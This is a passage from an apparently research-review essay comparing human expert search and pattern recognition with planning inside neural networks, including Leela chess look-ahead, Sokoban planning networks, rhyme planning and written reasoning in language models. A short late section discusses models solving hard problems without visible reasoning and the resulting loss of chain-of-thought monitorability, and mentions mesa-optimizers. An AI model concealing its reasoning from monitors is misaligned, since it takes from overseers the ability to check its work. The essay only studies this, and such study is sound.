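In four-in-a-row, recognition and search improve together, at least over the first few hours of practice. Players notice more, remember the important patterns better and plan further ahead. Better recognition plausibly causes the deeper planning, but no experiment described here has trained people only to recognise patterns and then measured their planning depth. Kuperwajs and colleagues' 2026 review mentions a proposal that chess novices become experts through better search, and experts become grandmasters through better recognition. The four-in-a-row experiments can't test this because they cover only a few hours of practice at a simpler game.

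Research on thinking time suggests that practice could reduce search in some positions and increase it in others. A strong player can move at once when the obvious move is right, and save time for positions where it may be wrong. This fits Campitelli and Gobet's view that experts adapt their search to the position, and it would help explain why some studies of chess players find that search increases with skill and others do not.

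The research on thinking time also bears on Matthew Barnett's argument that people hardly count as optimizers. Occasional search can have a large effect, as in the example of the imaginary prisoner. Chess players also tend to think longer when extra thought is more likely to improve their choice. But the correlations in the chess data are weak, so people are far from perfect at choosing when to search.

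The game-playing networks have had little opportunity to learn when to think, because AlphaGo Zero's search in training and a single forward pass both do a fixed amount of work, however obvious the move is. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, finds that researchers have studied confidence and stopping decisions much less in artificial players than in people. Language models that write out their reasoning can vary how long they think, but *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes them as poor at matching that length to the problem.

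## 2024 to 2026: look-ahead and heuristics inside a single forward pass

Leela's network is a transformer, so it goes through the same number of steps for every position. *Searching for Search* argued in 2022 that this should make many kinds of search hard for a transformer to learn.

In a single forward pass, information in a transformer only moves up through the layers, so the number of layers strictly limits how many steps can follow one another. AlphaGo Zero's programmed search ran 1,600 simulations for each move, and each one depended on earlier results. A network with 15 layers couldn't run that many in sequence even if each layer could carry out a whole simulation.

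Each layer also has its own parameters, so a transformer has to learn a separate copy of any procedure it uses in more than one layer. By contrast, programmed search calls one evaluation function thousands of times, and Gobet's model of a chess player uses one store of patterns for every position the player imagines. If a transformer needed two layers to work out each ply, a 15-layer transformer could look at most seven plies ahead, and it would have to learn seven separate copies of the rule for how a knight moves.

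This makes long, repeated search unlikely but still allows a short search. Each layer works on all 64 squares at once, so a network could follow several lines in parallel for a few plies. The limit is much looser for recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly, and for language models that write out their reasoning.

### A rook on h4

Jenner and colleagues wanted to study positions where Leela's network was likely to look ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and tried them on a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. If the weak network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%, they discarded the puzzle, because a simple heuristic might be enough to solve it. They kept a remaining puzzle only if Leela gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. That left about 22,500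 puzzles.

In the paper's main example, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. If the network computes this sequence before choosing the knight move, it should contain information about a rook on h4.

To look for this information, Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching*, which means replacing some of the numbers inside a network with numbers from a different run. They changed one detail of the position, such as adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked, then ran the network on the altered position and saved its internal numbers. Next, they ran it on the original position, but swapped in the saved numbers for one square at one layer. If this made the network much less likely to play the winning move, that square had held information the network used to choose that move. They chose alterations that hardly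 changed the weak network's output, so simple heuristics were unlikely to explain the effect.

The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the square of the knight move mattered most in the last layers. The square where the rook would land mattered a great deal in the middle layers. Across all the puzzles, swapping the numbers for the square of the player's second move at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the chance of the right move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the other squares, the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

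The researchers also trained a *probe*, a small model that predicts something from a network's internal numbers. The probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on an untrained copy of the network reached only 15%, so the first probe's accuracy came from information in the trained network, not from the probe computing the answer itself.

Leela's transformer has 360 attention heads, the components that move information between squares. One head often carries information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that connection, one of about 1.5 million, was enough to lower a 50% chance of the right move to 18% or less.

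Other heads follow the way the pieces move. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly through the layers. The network therefore learned the knight's move many times over, so the need for separate copies evidently doesn't completely prevent such learning.

These experiments show that the network represents a future move and that its choice of move depends on that representation. They don't show search, because Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play and did not check whether the network compares lines. The closest human case is Klein's commander at the car crash, who imagined lifting off the roof and didn't consider anything else.

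The network may also be doing something closer to recognition. A player who recognises a smothered mate, for example, has the whole sequence in mind without much calculation. A network that had learned many short sequences like this would also represent the rook on h4, so patching and probing could give much the same results.

The choice of puzzles makes this more plausible. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. This was true of only 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this feature, so part of the mechanism may be specialised for sacrifices.

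### Two good moves at once

Cruz repeated these tests on longer puzzles. His probes still detected some information about the player's fourth move (the seventh ply of the line), but with low accuracy. The attention head that carried information back from the player's second move also carried it back from later moves. This suggests a procedure that works at several depths, which a collection of memorized sequences would not need.

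The procedure depended heavily on the type of position. The head was most active when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to. It mattered more in positions that led to checkmate, while a different head was more important in long lines without checkmate. Cruz could not tell whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

He also tested whether the network looks ahead along more than one line. He found 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, where the network gave each a probability of about 50%. When he patched the square of the second move in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line. It therefore had information about both continuations, and both affected its choice.

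This is the best evidence that Leela's network compares alternatives, but it isn't conclusive. The network's output probabilities add up to 100%, so making one of two favoured moves less likely automatically makes the other more likely. Each continuation may simply add support to its own first move, with no comparison between continuations until the final output.

That could still count as a small search if the amount of support reflects how good each continuation is. The masters in Gobet's Swiss study also considered few base moves, but they examined each one at length, and there is no sign that the network searches as extensively.

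### Winning moves that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues studied what the network would play if it stopped early. They passed the output of each layer straight to the part of the network that chooses a move. In a tournament between these shortened networks, the rating rose from 351 with no layers to 1117 after twelve, and the last three layers raised it to 2268.

Leela's network doesn't quite fit the suggestion in *Searching for Search* that transformers find candidate answers in early layers and refine them afterwards. The middle layers' ranking of moves barely correlates with the final ranking. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a greedy capture to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and finally to the correct knight sacrifice.

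Sometimes the network ranks the winning move first in a middle layer but ends up playing a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 difficult puzzles where this happened, more than a third as many as the network solved under similar criteria. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

The researchers repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles and found similar signs of look-ahead, so luck is a less likely explanation for why some of the many layers ranked the right move first. Probes could predict the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had dropped. They concluded that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the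 solution.

That preference is probably useful in most games. The last layer, where most of these solutions disappear, also adds about 600 rating points. The researchers ran these puzzles through the search that produces the network's training data, and it gave the correct move an average of 93% of its simulations, so the training target was not at fault.

In 97% of the dropped puzzles, the network's value output gave a higher value to the position after the correct move than to the one after the move the network chose. A program that tried only those two moves and compared the values would have solved nearly all of these puzzles. The network doesn't reliably make this comparison within one forward pass, even when it represents the winning line.

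This resembles the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar idea keeps chess players from finding a better one. But those players kept looking at the wrong part of the board and often missed the shorter win, whereas the network computes the answer and then discards it. For the argument about mesa-optimizers, this means that finding a look-ahead mechanism in a network isn't enough to predict its behavior.

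### Plans for pushing boxes

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move, which gives it nine steps of computation per move. It also carries its internal state over to the next move, so it can continue the same plan. It learned from rewards alone, without being given a search procedure or a model of how each move changes the board.

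Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for each square, which way the network would later push a box off it. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The probes showed the network extending the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels it started with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, and replaced it with a longer one.

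To test whether these plans controlled the network's behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's activations to remove the short route from the plan. After changes at the last layer, the network walked the long way 98.8% of the time and pushed a box the long way 80.6% of the time. Random changes of similar size had the same effects 28% and 4% of the time.

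Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also found that making a similar network wait six steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without the wait, it often pushed the first box too early and made the level impossible to solve.

The network also sometimes gained time to plan by walking in a circle early in a level, without touching any box, although every step reduced its reward. It tended to do this when its plan was still poor, and the plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, these mostly stood still instead.

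Chess players also take longer when more thought is likely to change their decision. This network learned to do much the same without a reward for thinking.

It is less clear whether the network searches. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found strong evidence that it has a plan, meaning a sequence of future actions, but none that it holds several plans at once and compares them. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search.

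In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's parameters directly and found that some internal numbers stand for moves such as "push the box right from this square" or "push it down". The network extends a route a few squares at a time by repeating the same small operation. When a route hits a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, so another route can replace it.

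In one level, a box could reach its target by going right and then down, or down and then right. Both routes were active in the network at first, but the directions suppress each other, so the slightly stronger route soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections that caused this suppression, both routes stayed active.

This is closer to search than anything found in Leela's network, because the network represents alternative routes side by side and selects one. But the network doesn't seem to calculate how much reward each route would bring. The training reward penalises every step, yet the numbers that represent a route do not reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects to the target first, and the researchers could use this to make the network take the longer one.

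The network therefore behaves rather like Klein's fire commanders, who accepted the first workable action instead of looking for the best. But the commanders considered their options one at a time, whereas the network develops several at once.

Taufeeque and colleagues say this shows that mesa-optimizers that act towards goals exist. That seems right if the strength of a route counts as a score. Someone who requires an objective separate from the plans it evaluates, as in a programmed search, could still disagree. Either way, the network is very small, with about 1.3 million parameters, and plays one kind of puzzle.

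Hobbhahn and Peigné had expected that networks trained on mazes or chess would not solve them by repeating the same simple step, but this network does something very similar in Sokoban. Vendrov had accepted that recurrent networks might reuse one procedure for many subproblems, and he seems to have been right. But recurrence may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence.

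### Subtraction by rules of thumb

Most children learn a short, general procedure for arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models answer questions such as 226 − 68 in a single forward pass and found no such procedure.

The researchers identified the artificial neurons that affected the answer most. In one model, about 200 per layer in the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of its performance. Each tended to respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron responded to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range slightly more likely. They could classify 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics of this kind.

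Many rules together can give the answer even though no single rule does. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers from 155 to 165. Only 158, the right answer, fits all three.

This is much like Chase and Simon's account of chess memory, in which thousands of specific patterns each bring a response to mind. Unlike chess, subtraction doesn't involve choosing between actions, so even a compact procedure for it would not be a search. Nikankin and colleagues also provide evidence against the more general idea that training favours short descriptions of behaviour, because the models learned many narrow rules although a compact method was available.

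Still, the models were small by 2026 standards, and the numbers only went up to about 1,000. Researchers also find simple rules more easily than complicated procedures, so studies like this may overstate how much of a network consists of simple rules.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku often identifies possible rhyming words before it starts writing the second line of a rhyming couplet. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, per forward pass, so it could instead improvise the line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end.

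In one example, the first line of a rhyming couplet ends with "grab it". Before the model started the second line, its activations already represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line ending with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending with "habit", which shows that the intended rhyme affected the words before it.

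The model had more than one candidate word here, but that doesn't show that it compared them by working out the line each would need. Both words may have become active because they rhyme and fit the subject, and the model may have used the more active one, much as a chess player sees moves in a familiar position before calculating. A reader of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about the research, noticed a parallel with one of its maths examples, where Claude settled on a final number and then found steps that led to it.

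Lindsey and colleagues studied a single model qualitatively. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, proposed much simpler ways to test for this kind of planning and tried them on rhyming and question answering.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict the rhyme from different points in the text. If a model prepares its rhyme at the line break, a probe there should do better than one at the first word of the new line. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, the line-break probe did clearly better only for the largest model. For models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the difference could have been zero.

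Models can also rhyme without much planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gave Qwen3 models 985 first lines to complete. The larger models produced a full rhyme more than half the time, but the study found little planning. On other tasks, larger Qwen3 models planned more successfully than smaller ones.

The two Qwen3 results can both be true, because a probe can detect information that a model hardly uses. Even if the largest model represents a likely rhyme at the line break, it may still generate most of the line without using that information.

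## 2022 to 2026: written reasoning as a counterpart to deliberation

A language model that has to answer at once is much like a grandmaster with one second to move. It has a single forward pass to choose the first word of its answer, however hard the question is. In 2022, researchers found that models do much better on reasoning problems if they write out intermediate steps first (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Either a few worked examples in the prompt or the words "Let's think step by step" could get models to do this. This intermediate text is *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, and the text for one question is a *trace*.

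### Five cups and a ball

Writing helps because the model runs again for every *token* (a word or part of a word). Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the next pass can build on earlier results from its first layer onward.

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups 64 times. A model given the list of swaps can write down the ball's position after each one, so that each pass handles only one swap. To answer in a single pass, it needs a cleverer method, such as combining neighbouring swaps into 32 double swaps, then combining those into 16, and so on until one is left, which takes six rounds. But each doubling of the list adds a round, and the model has a fixed number of layers, so this method fails once the list is long enough.

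*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can carry out *T* operations one after another if it writes *T* tokens. Without written steps, its depth limits how many it can carry out. If the number of tokens can grow as a polynomial of the input's length, such as its square, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof that written steps expand what transformers can solve relies on conjectures in complexity theory that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

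The gain depends on how much the model writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the gain is small if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The paper also notes that such results concern what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, not whether training will find them. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the proofs typically have the transformer imitate a simple computer and write down the computer's state after every step. A transformer could therefore in principle run a complete tree search in its text, but these results give no reason to expect that it will learn to do so.

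### Rewarding only the answer

R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented case of a model that learned to write longer reasoning. DeepSeek started with a language model it had trained to predict text, then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but not for any particular way of reasoning.

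The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and training scored each response against the rest of its group:

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

For example, if a right answer is worth 1 and four of the 16 responses are right, those four score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. The learning algorithm then makes the text of the right responses more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from, so it improves only through questions it can sometimes answer.

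Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Choosing the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The responses also became much longer. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one stage it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often.

Reinforcement learning may mostly have made existing ways of reasoning more common, although DeepSeek presents the model as developing its strategies by itself. The original model's training data already included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages containing answers written by other AI models. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length after 8,200 training steps, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

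R1-Zero is still some evidence that selection by results can produce a system that searches. Its training rewarded only answers and format, and the model came to write out alternatives and choose between them without anyone programming a search. But the comparison with evolution is loose, because R1-Zero could draw on a huge amount of human writing, much of it by people working through problems, and evolution had no such examples.

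R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To train the final R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, DeepSeek added thousands of examples in a conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. R1's reasoning sounds like a person thinking aloud partly because DeepSeek trained the model to write that way.

DeepSeek also had a partly trained model write several responses to each question, kept the correct ones, and used about 600,000 of them for further training. This resembles expert iteration, the method behind the Hex program. But the Hex network learned to give the search's answer directly, while R1 learned to write out the reasoning before the answer, so this step didn't turn its deliberation into intuition.

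By November 2026, every frontier model wrote reasoning before it answered, according to *Exstill* (2026). Companies now let customers choose how much a model reasons, and the settings for OpenAI's models run from "none" to "max".

### Traces and think-aloud records

Researchers can study a model's reasoning trace much as de Groot and Gobet studied what chess players said, by counting the candidates considered, measuring the length of each line of reasoning, and counting the returns to earlier ideas. Most of this work uses models with openly available traces because many companies show only summaries of their models' reasoning.

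Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, gave models 600 Go problems in which one move saves or captures a group of stones. They used another language model to turn each trace into a search tree. When the models had to find the move without a list of options, they chose correctly in these percentages of cases:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search without a network | 5 | 1 | 1 |
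| Kimi-K2.5 | 28 | 11 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 21 | 19 |
| KataGo, a Go program with a network | 49 | 46 | 43 |

KataGo and the unguided search could each run up to 200 simulations per problem. Gemini did better than KataGo on the easy problems but much worse on the others, which require longer sequences of moves.

The models often did not propose the right move, or dropped it after a brief look. On easy problems, Kimi chose the right move 52% of the time when given four options, but only 28% of the time without them.

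Kimi's trees on the open problems contained about 25 moves and judgements, and the longest line was about five plies. Gobet's Swiss players considered more positions and looked further ahead, though in a different game. But Kimi generated about 30,000 tokens per problem, or more than 1,000 for each item in the tree. Campitelli's grandmaster named about 12 positions a minute, enough time to say perhaps a dozen words about each. Much of Kimi's text probably repeats earlier analysis or works out where the stones are. When Bai and colleagues read failed traces, they found models misreading coordinates, losing track of the board and getting stuck in loops.

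The paper concludes that stronger models organise their search better. This is partly true by definition, because half of its measure of search efficiency depends on how early the right move appears. A model that recognises the right move at once scores well even if it is bad at comparing moves.

### Lines that don't affect the move

Chen and colleagues did a similar study of four-in-a-row, using 9,696 traces from 14 models. The models' longest lines averaged 1.0 to 3.5 plies, depending on the model, compared with the four to six plies that van Opheusden and colleagues estimated for people. The comparison is loose because the human estimates are probably too high and the model figures count only moves written in the text.

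Models that considered more first moves won more games. Once the researchers took this into account, looking further ahead made no measurable difference. They then tested whether the models used their longer lines at all. They predicted each model's move in two ways, either by evaluating the end of every line in its tree and working backwards, or by evaluating only the position right after each candidate move. In turns where just one of these predictions was correct, the one using only the next position was right 1,236 times and the one using the full tree 512 times.

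Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of three models' traces and had the models choose again. When they deleted the conclusion and everything about the chosen move, the choice changed in 32% to 60% of turns. When they restored only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the longer lines as well hardly reduced this further.

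So the models rely on what they write, but apparently not on the part that most resembles deep search. The deletion result could also have occurred because the longer lines usually confirm the first judgement, or because a model can work out their results again without writing them down. The first explanation is less likely because the comparison of predictions shows that the models often went against their own longer lines.

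### Wandering

Searching well also requires keeping track of what has been tried. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) argues that reasoning models do this badly. One of its tests was the 24 Game, where the player must make 24 from four numbers. With 12, 13, 2 and 8, one solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude Sonnet 3.7 tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times, as if for the first time, before giving a correct solution. QwQ-32B alternated between two failed ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

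Lu and colleagues use a simple formula to show why such habits might go unnoticed on easy problems. Suppose a solution lies *d* choices deep, there are *m* solutions, and at each choice the model has a probability *q* of not skipping the branch it needs. Its chance of finding at least one solution is

1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*

If *q* is 0.9 and there are eight solutions, the model almost always succeeds at a depth of 5. Its chance falls to 69% at a depth of 20 and to 12% at a depth of 40. The exact numbers are unreliable because the formula treats the solutions as independent, although several may lie behind the same skipped branch. But the formula shows how a model can get nearly perfect scores on shallow problems and then fail suddenly on deeper ones.

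Later studies counted these mistakes in more detail. In the 24 Game, *ARBOR* (2026) found that 6.9% of the branches that models abandoned contained the solution they eventually gave. When models recomputed a result, they had typically switched branches 12 times since first computing it. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 traces from a small model, Qwen3-8B, on competition problems. Wrong traces contained more changes of mind than right ones, especially in bursts late in the trace. These changes may not have caused the errors, since a model that is stuck is more likely to try something else.

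People don't search systematically either. Lu and colleagues count a search as systematic only if every step is necessary, and few of the chess players' records would meet that standard. When Gobet's masters returned to a move, however, they had mostly not tried a different one in between, while weaker players switched between moves more often. In that respect, the wandering models resemble weaker players. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) collected nearly 5,000 records of people playing the 24 Game and turned them into search graphs, so researchers could compare people and models on the same task.

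### Spending effort where it pays

Like chess players, reasoning models think longer about some problems than others. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. In *Reason to Play* (2026), a DeepSeek model learning an unfamiliar game wrote long traces at the start of each attempt and when something new happened, but short ones during routine play.

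Models also tend to use more tokens on questions that take people longer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports this for questions about which explanation is best, after controlling for question length. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that giving two OpenAI models a larger reasoning budget didn't change how closely their effort matched people's. Two very different systems can both need longer for hard questions, so such correlations don't show that people and models reason in the same way, as *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) warns.

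Harder problems do not always benefit more from thinking, since one that is far too hard may use up a lot of thought for nothing. The models do less well at matching the amount they reason to the benefit. R1 wrote an average of 1,388 tokens on primary-school arithmetic problems, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that it could write nearly half as much with little loss of accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two mid-sized models on hard competition problems with budgets of up to 16,000 tokens, and their accuracy peaked at about 12,000. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), higher effort settings often bring only small gains in accuracy, although reasoning already makes up about 95% of the cost of a typical run.

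One likely reason is that training often doesn't penalize longer reasoning. R1-Zero received the same reward for a right answer after 500 tokens as after 30,000, as long as it stayed within the token limit. By contrast, a chess player's clock runs while they think, and the network that learned to pause in Sokoban lost some reward with every step.

### One network, two ways of answering

Dual-process theory fits these models in some ways, with direct answers as Type 1 thinking and written reasoning as Type 2. Like Type 1 thinking, a forward pass runs automatically whenever there is input. The written text stores intermediate results, much like working memory, and lets a model consider a position that isn't on the board.

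But in a reasoning model, the same network, with the same parameters, writes both the reasoning and the answer, so no second system takes over when a question is hard. Some products do combine two networks. For example, *Exstill* describes how GPT-5 sends each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer. Engineers designed that division, and it doesn't show that either network contains two systems.

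*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) made reasoning models skip the written reasoning and answer directly. On one set of formal mathematics problems, a single attempt with reasoning solved 34.8%, while several direct attempts, with a program checking the proofs, solved 36.4% and used about a quarter as many tokens. The network could evidently produce good proofs without deliberating first. However, it relied on the program to pick them out, and generating several candidates and keeping one that passes a test is a kind of search.

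Frankish's proposal that System 1 generates and sustains System 2 thinking fits these models better than the view that the two systems are separate. Each token of a reasoning trace comes from a forward pass, which may rely mostly on heuristics.

The trace also may not show how the model reached its answer, just as chess players' accounts in the Einstellung experiments didn't match their eye movements. A model can write lines that don't affect its choice, as in four-in-a-row, and it can switch answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that repeat their internal calculations instead of producing text. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then settled on another. In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.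 This looks like a quick association followed by a correction, which is what a default-interventionist would expect from a person.

### Hard problems without visible reasoning

Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that one recent model, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes. Wang, Low and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

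Pretraining could give a model something like an expert's practised intuition. The model sees many worked problems, and if it predicts the next line of a solution more accurately, it has probably learned more about which results follow from which situations. It could then recognise in one step what an earlier model had to work out in several. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, for example, reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating against humans without searching ahead.

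It could also be hidden deliberation, more like a person doing a sum in their head. A larger network often has more layers, so it can carry out more steps before it writes anything. Some designs also run the same layers several times for each token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is built this way. If so, it shares this feature with the Sokoban network, which used its repeated layers to extend and revise a plan.

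Both explanations could be true, because better patterns make each hidden step more useful. Scores on hard problems can't distinguish between them, just as a correct move after five seconds doesn't show whether a grandmaster calculated. A better test would use unfamiliar problems that require only a few steps. A model that depends on practised patterns should do badly on these, while one that works through steps internally should still solve many of them. Researchers could then look for the intermediate results inside the network and change them, as Bush and colleagues did with plans in Sokoban, to see whether the answer changes.

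## Where people and networks differ

A grandmaster and a chess network may choose the same move even though they learned under very different limits, and those limits affect how useful search is. A person with a small memory and a few thousand games of experience may have to calculate where a network trained on millions of games does not.

### Memory

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the number is closer to four when people can't rehearse or regroup the items. Chunking lets each item hold more information but hardly changes how many items fit. A chess player therefore has to search one line at a time and remember how the first ended while imagining the second.

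A network can hold much more at once than a person can. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied the largest chess network that Ruoss and colleagues had trained. This network splits its input into 79 parts and represents each with 1,024 numbers, so every layer passes about 81,000 numbers to the next. A network may spread one concept over many numbers, so the total isn't a count of chunks, but it leaves plenty of room to represent several lines of play at once, much as the Sokoban network does with routes.

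A network can do many computations in parallel, so it is more likely than a person to search widely. Parallelism helps little with a long search, because a forward pass allows only a few steps in sequence. A wide network can also check a position for a huge number of patterns at once, and the better it recognizes them, the less it gains from searching.

Language models that write out their reasoning have another advantage, since they keep an exact record of it, while a person who calculates for 20 minutes without taking notes forgets much of the work. A written record makes a systematic search possible, but a model has to learn to use it. The models that Lu and colleagues tested on the 24 Game kept repeating failed calculations that were still in their text.

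### Practice and training data

A person who played ten games of chess a day for 30 years would play about 110,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days, about 45 times as many. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from 15.3 billion evaluations of chess moves. The Swiss amateur, at his pace of four positions a minute, would need more than 7,000 years to get through that many.

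The difference is even larger for language. Someone who heard and read 50,000 words a day for 60 years would take in about 1.1 billion words. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's 2024 technical report. That is very roughly 11 trillion words, or 10,000 times as many as the person would take in.

A network gets much more practice at a particular game than a person does, so it should need less search when playing it. A network that has seen many similar positions can learn a good response to them, while a person more often faces a position that fits no familiar pattern. People partly make up for having fewer examples by learning from explanations. A coach can warn a beginner about an exposed king in one sentence, but a network trained only on games has to learn the danger from the results.

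Training could push language models towards search or away from it. Their training text covers a huge variety of subjects, which should favour search if Hubinger and colleagues are right about variety. The text also includes many examples of people trying an idea, finding a mistake and starting again, and a model can learn to search partly by imitating them.

### The genome

The instructions that evolved for building a brain had to fit into very little space. *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, compares the size of the human genome with the number of connections in the brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four possibilities, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

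The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would need about 3.7 quadrillion bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador called this limit the *genomic bottleneck*. The genome therefore has to contain general rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* cites the genome's limited capacity as a reason why evolution, unlike gradient descent, would favour compact methods such as search. Ruoss and colleagues' network, which only plays chess, has 270 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they take up about 1.1 gigabytes, more than the human genome. The essay adds that future training methods might create a similar bottleneck, for example if many separate computers had to train one network while exchanging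 little data.

Zador's own examples make the link to search less convincing. He pointed out that spiders are born ready to hunt and that many other animals have complicated abilities without much learning. Evolution evidently fitted many heuristics into small genomes, so a small genome doesn't necessarily lead to search.

The genome is more like the code that sets up and trains a network than like the network's parameters. Both the genome and this code are short. Comparing the genome with the parameters is misleading because the genome contains nothing about chess. Players store what they learn by changing the connections in their brains, which have far more capacity than the genome.

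The genome may still help people search by giving them a general ability to imagine situations, which they can later apply to chess. A newly created network would have to learn this ability. This is a reason to expect less search in networks, but it concerns what a learner starts with, not how much it can store.

### Outside the familiar field

Expertise doesn't transfer well between fields, or even between parts of one field. Chess specialists lost the equivalent of about 200 rating points when Bilalić and colleagues gave them positions from openings they didn't play. Experts can still deliberate in an unfamiliar situation, because deliberation can be applied to any subject, but the result may be poor, as it was for the officers at the pumping station until people with experience arrived.

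A network trained on one game cannot fall back on calculation unless it has learned to calculate. In Chess960, a variant of chess, the pieces on each side's back row start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless. The rules are otherwise almost the same, and a grandmaster can still calculate. According to Lomasov and colleagues, Ruoss and colleagues' network drops from grandmaster strength in standard chess to closer to amateur level in Chess960.

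Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether the network represents strategic ideas that apply to both versions of the game. They trained probes on standard chess positions to detect six concepts, such as a knight outpost (a square where enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away). The best kind of probe detected outposts with 84% accuracy in standard chess and 72% in Chess960. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of an abstract understanding of chess.

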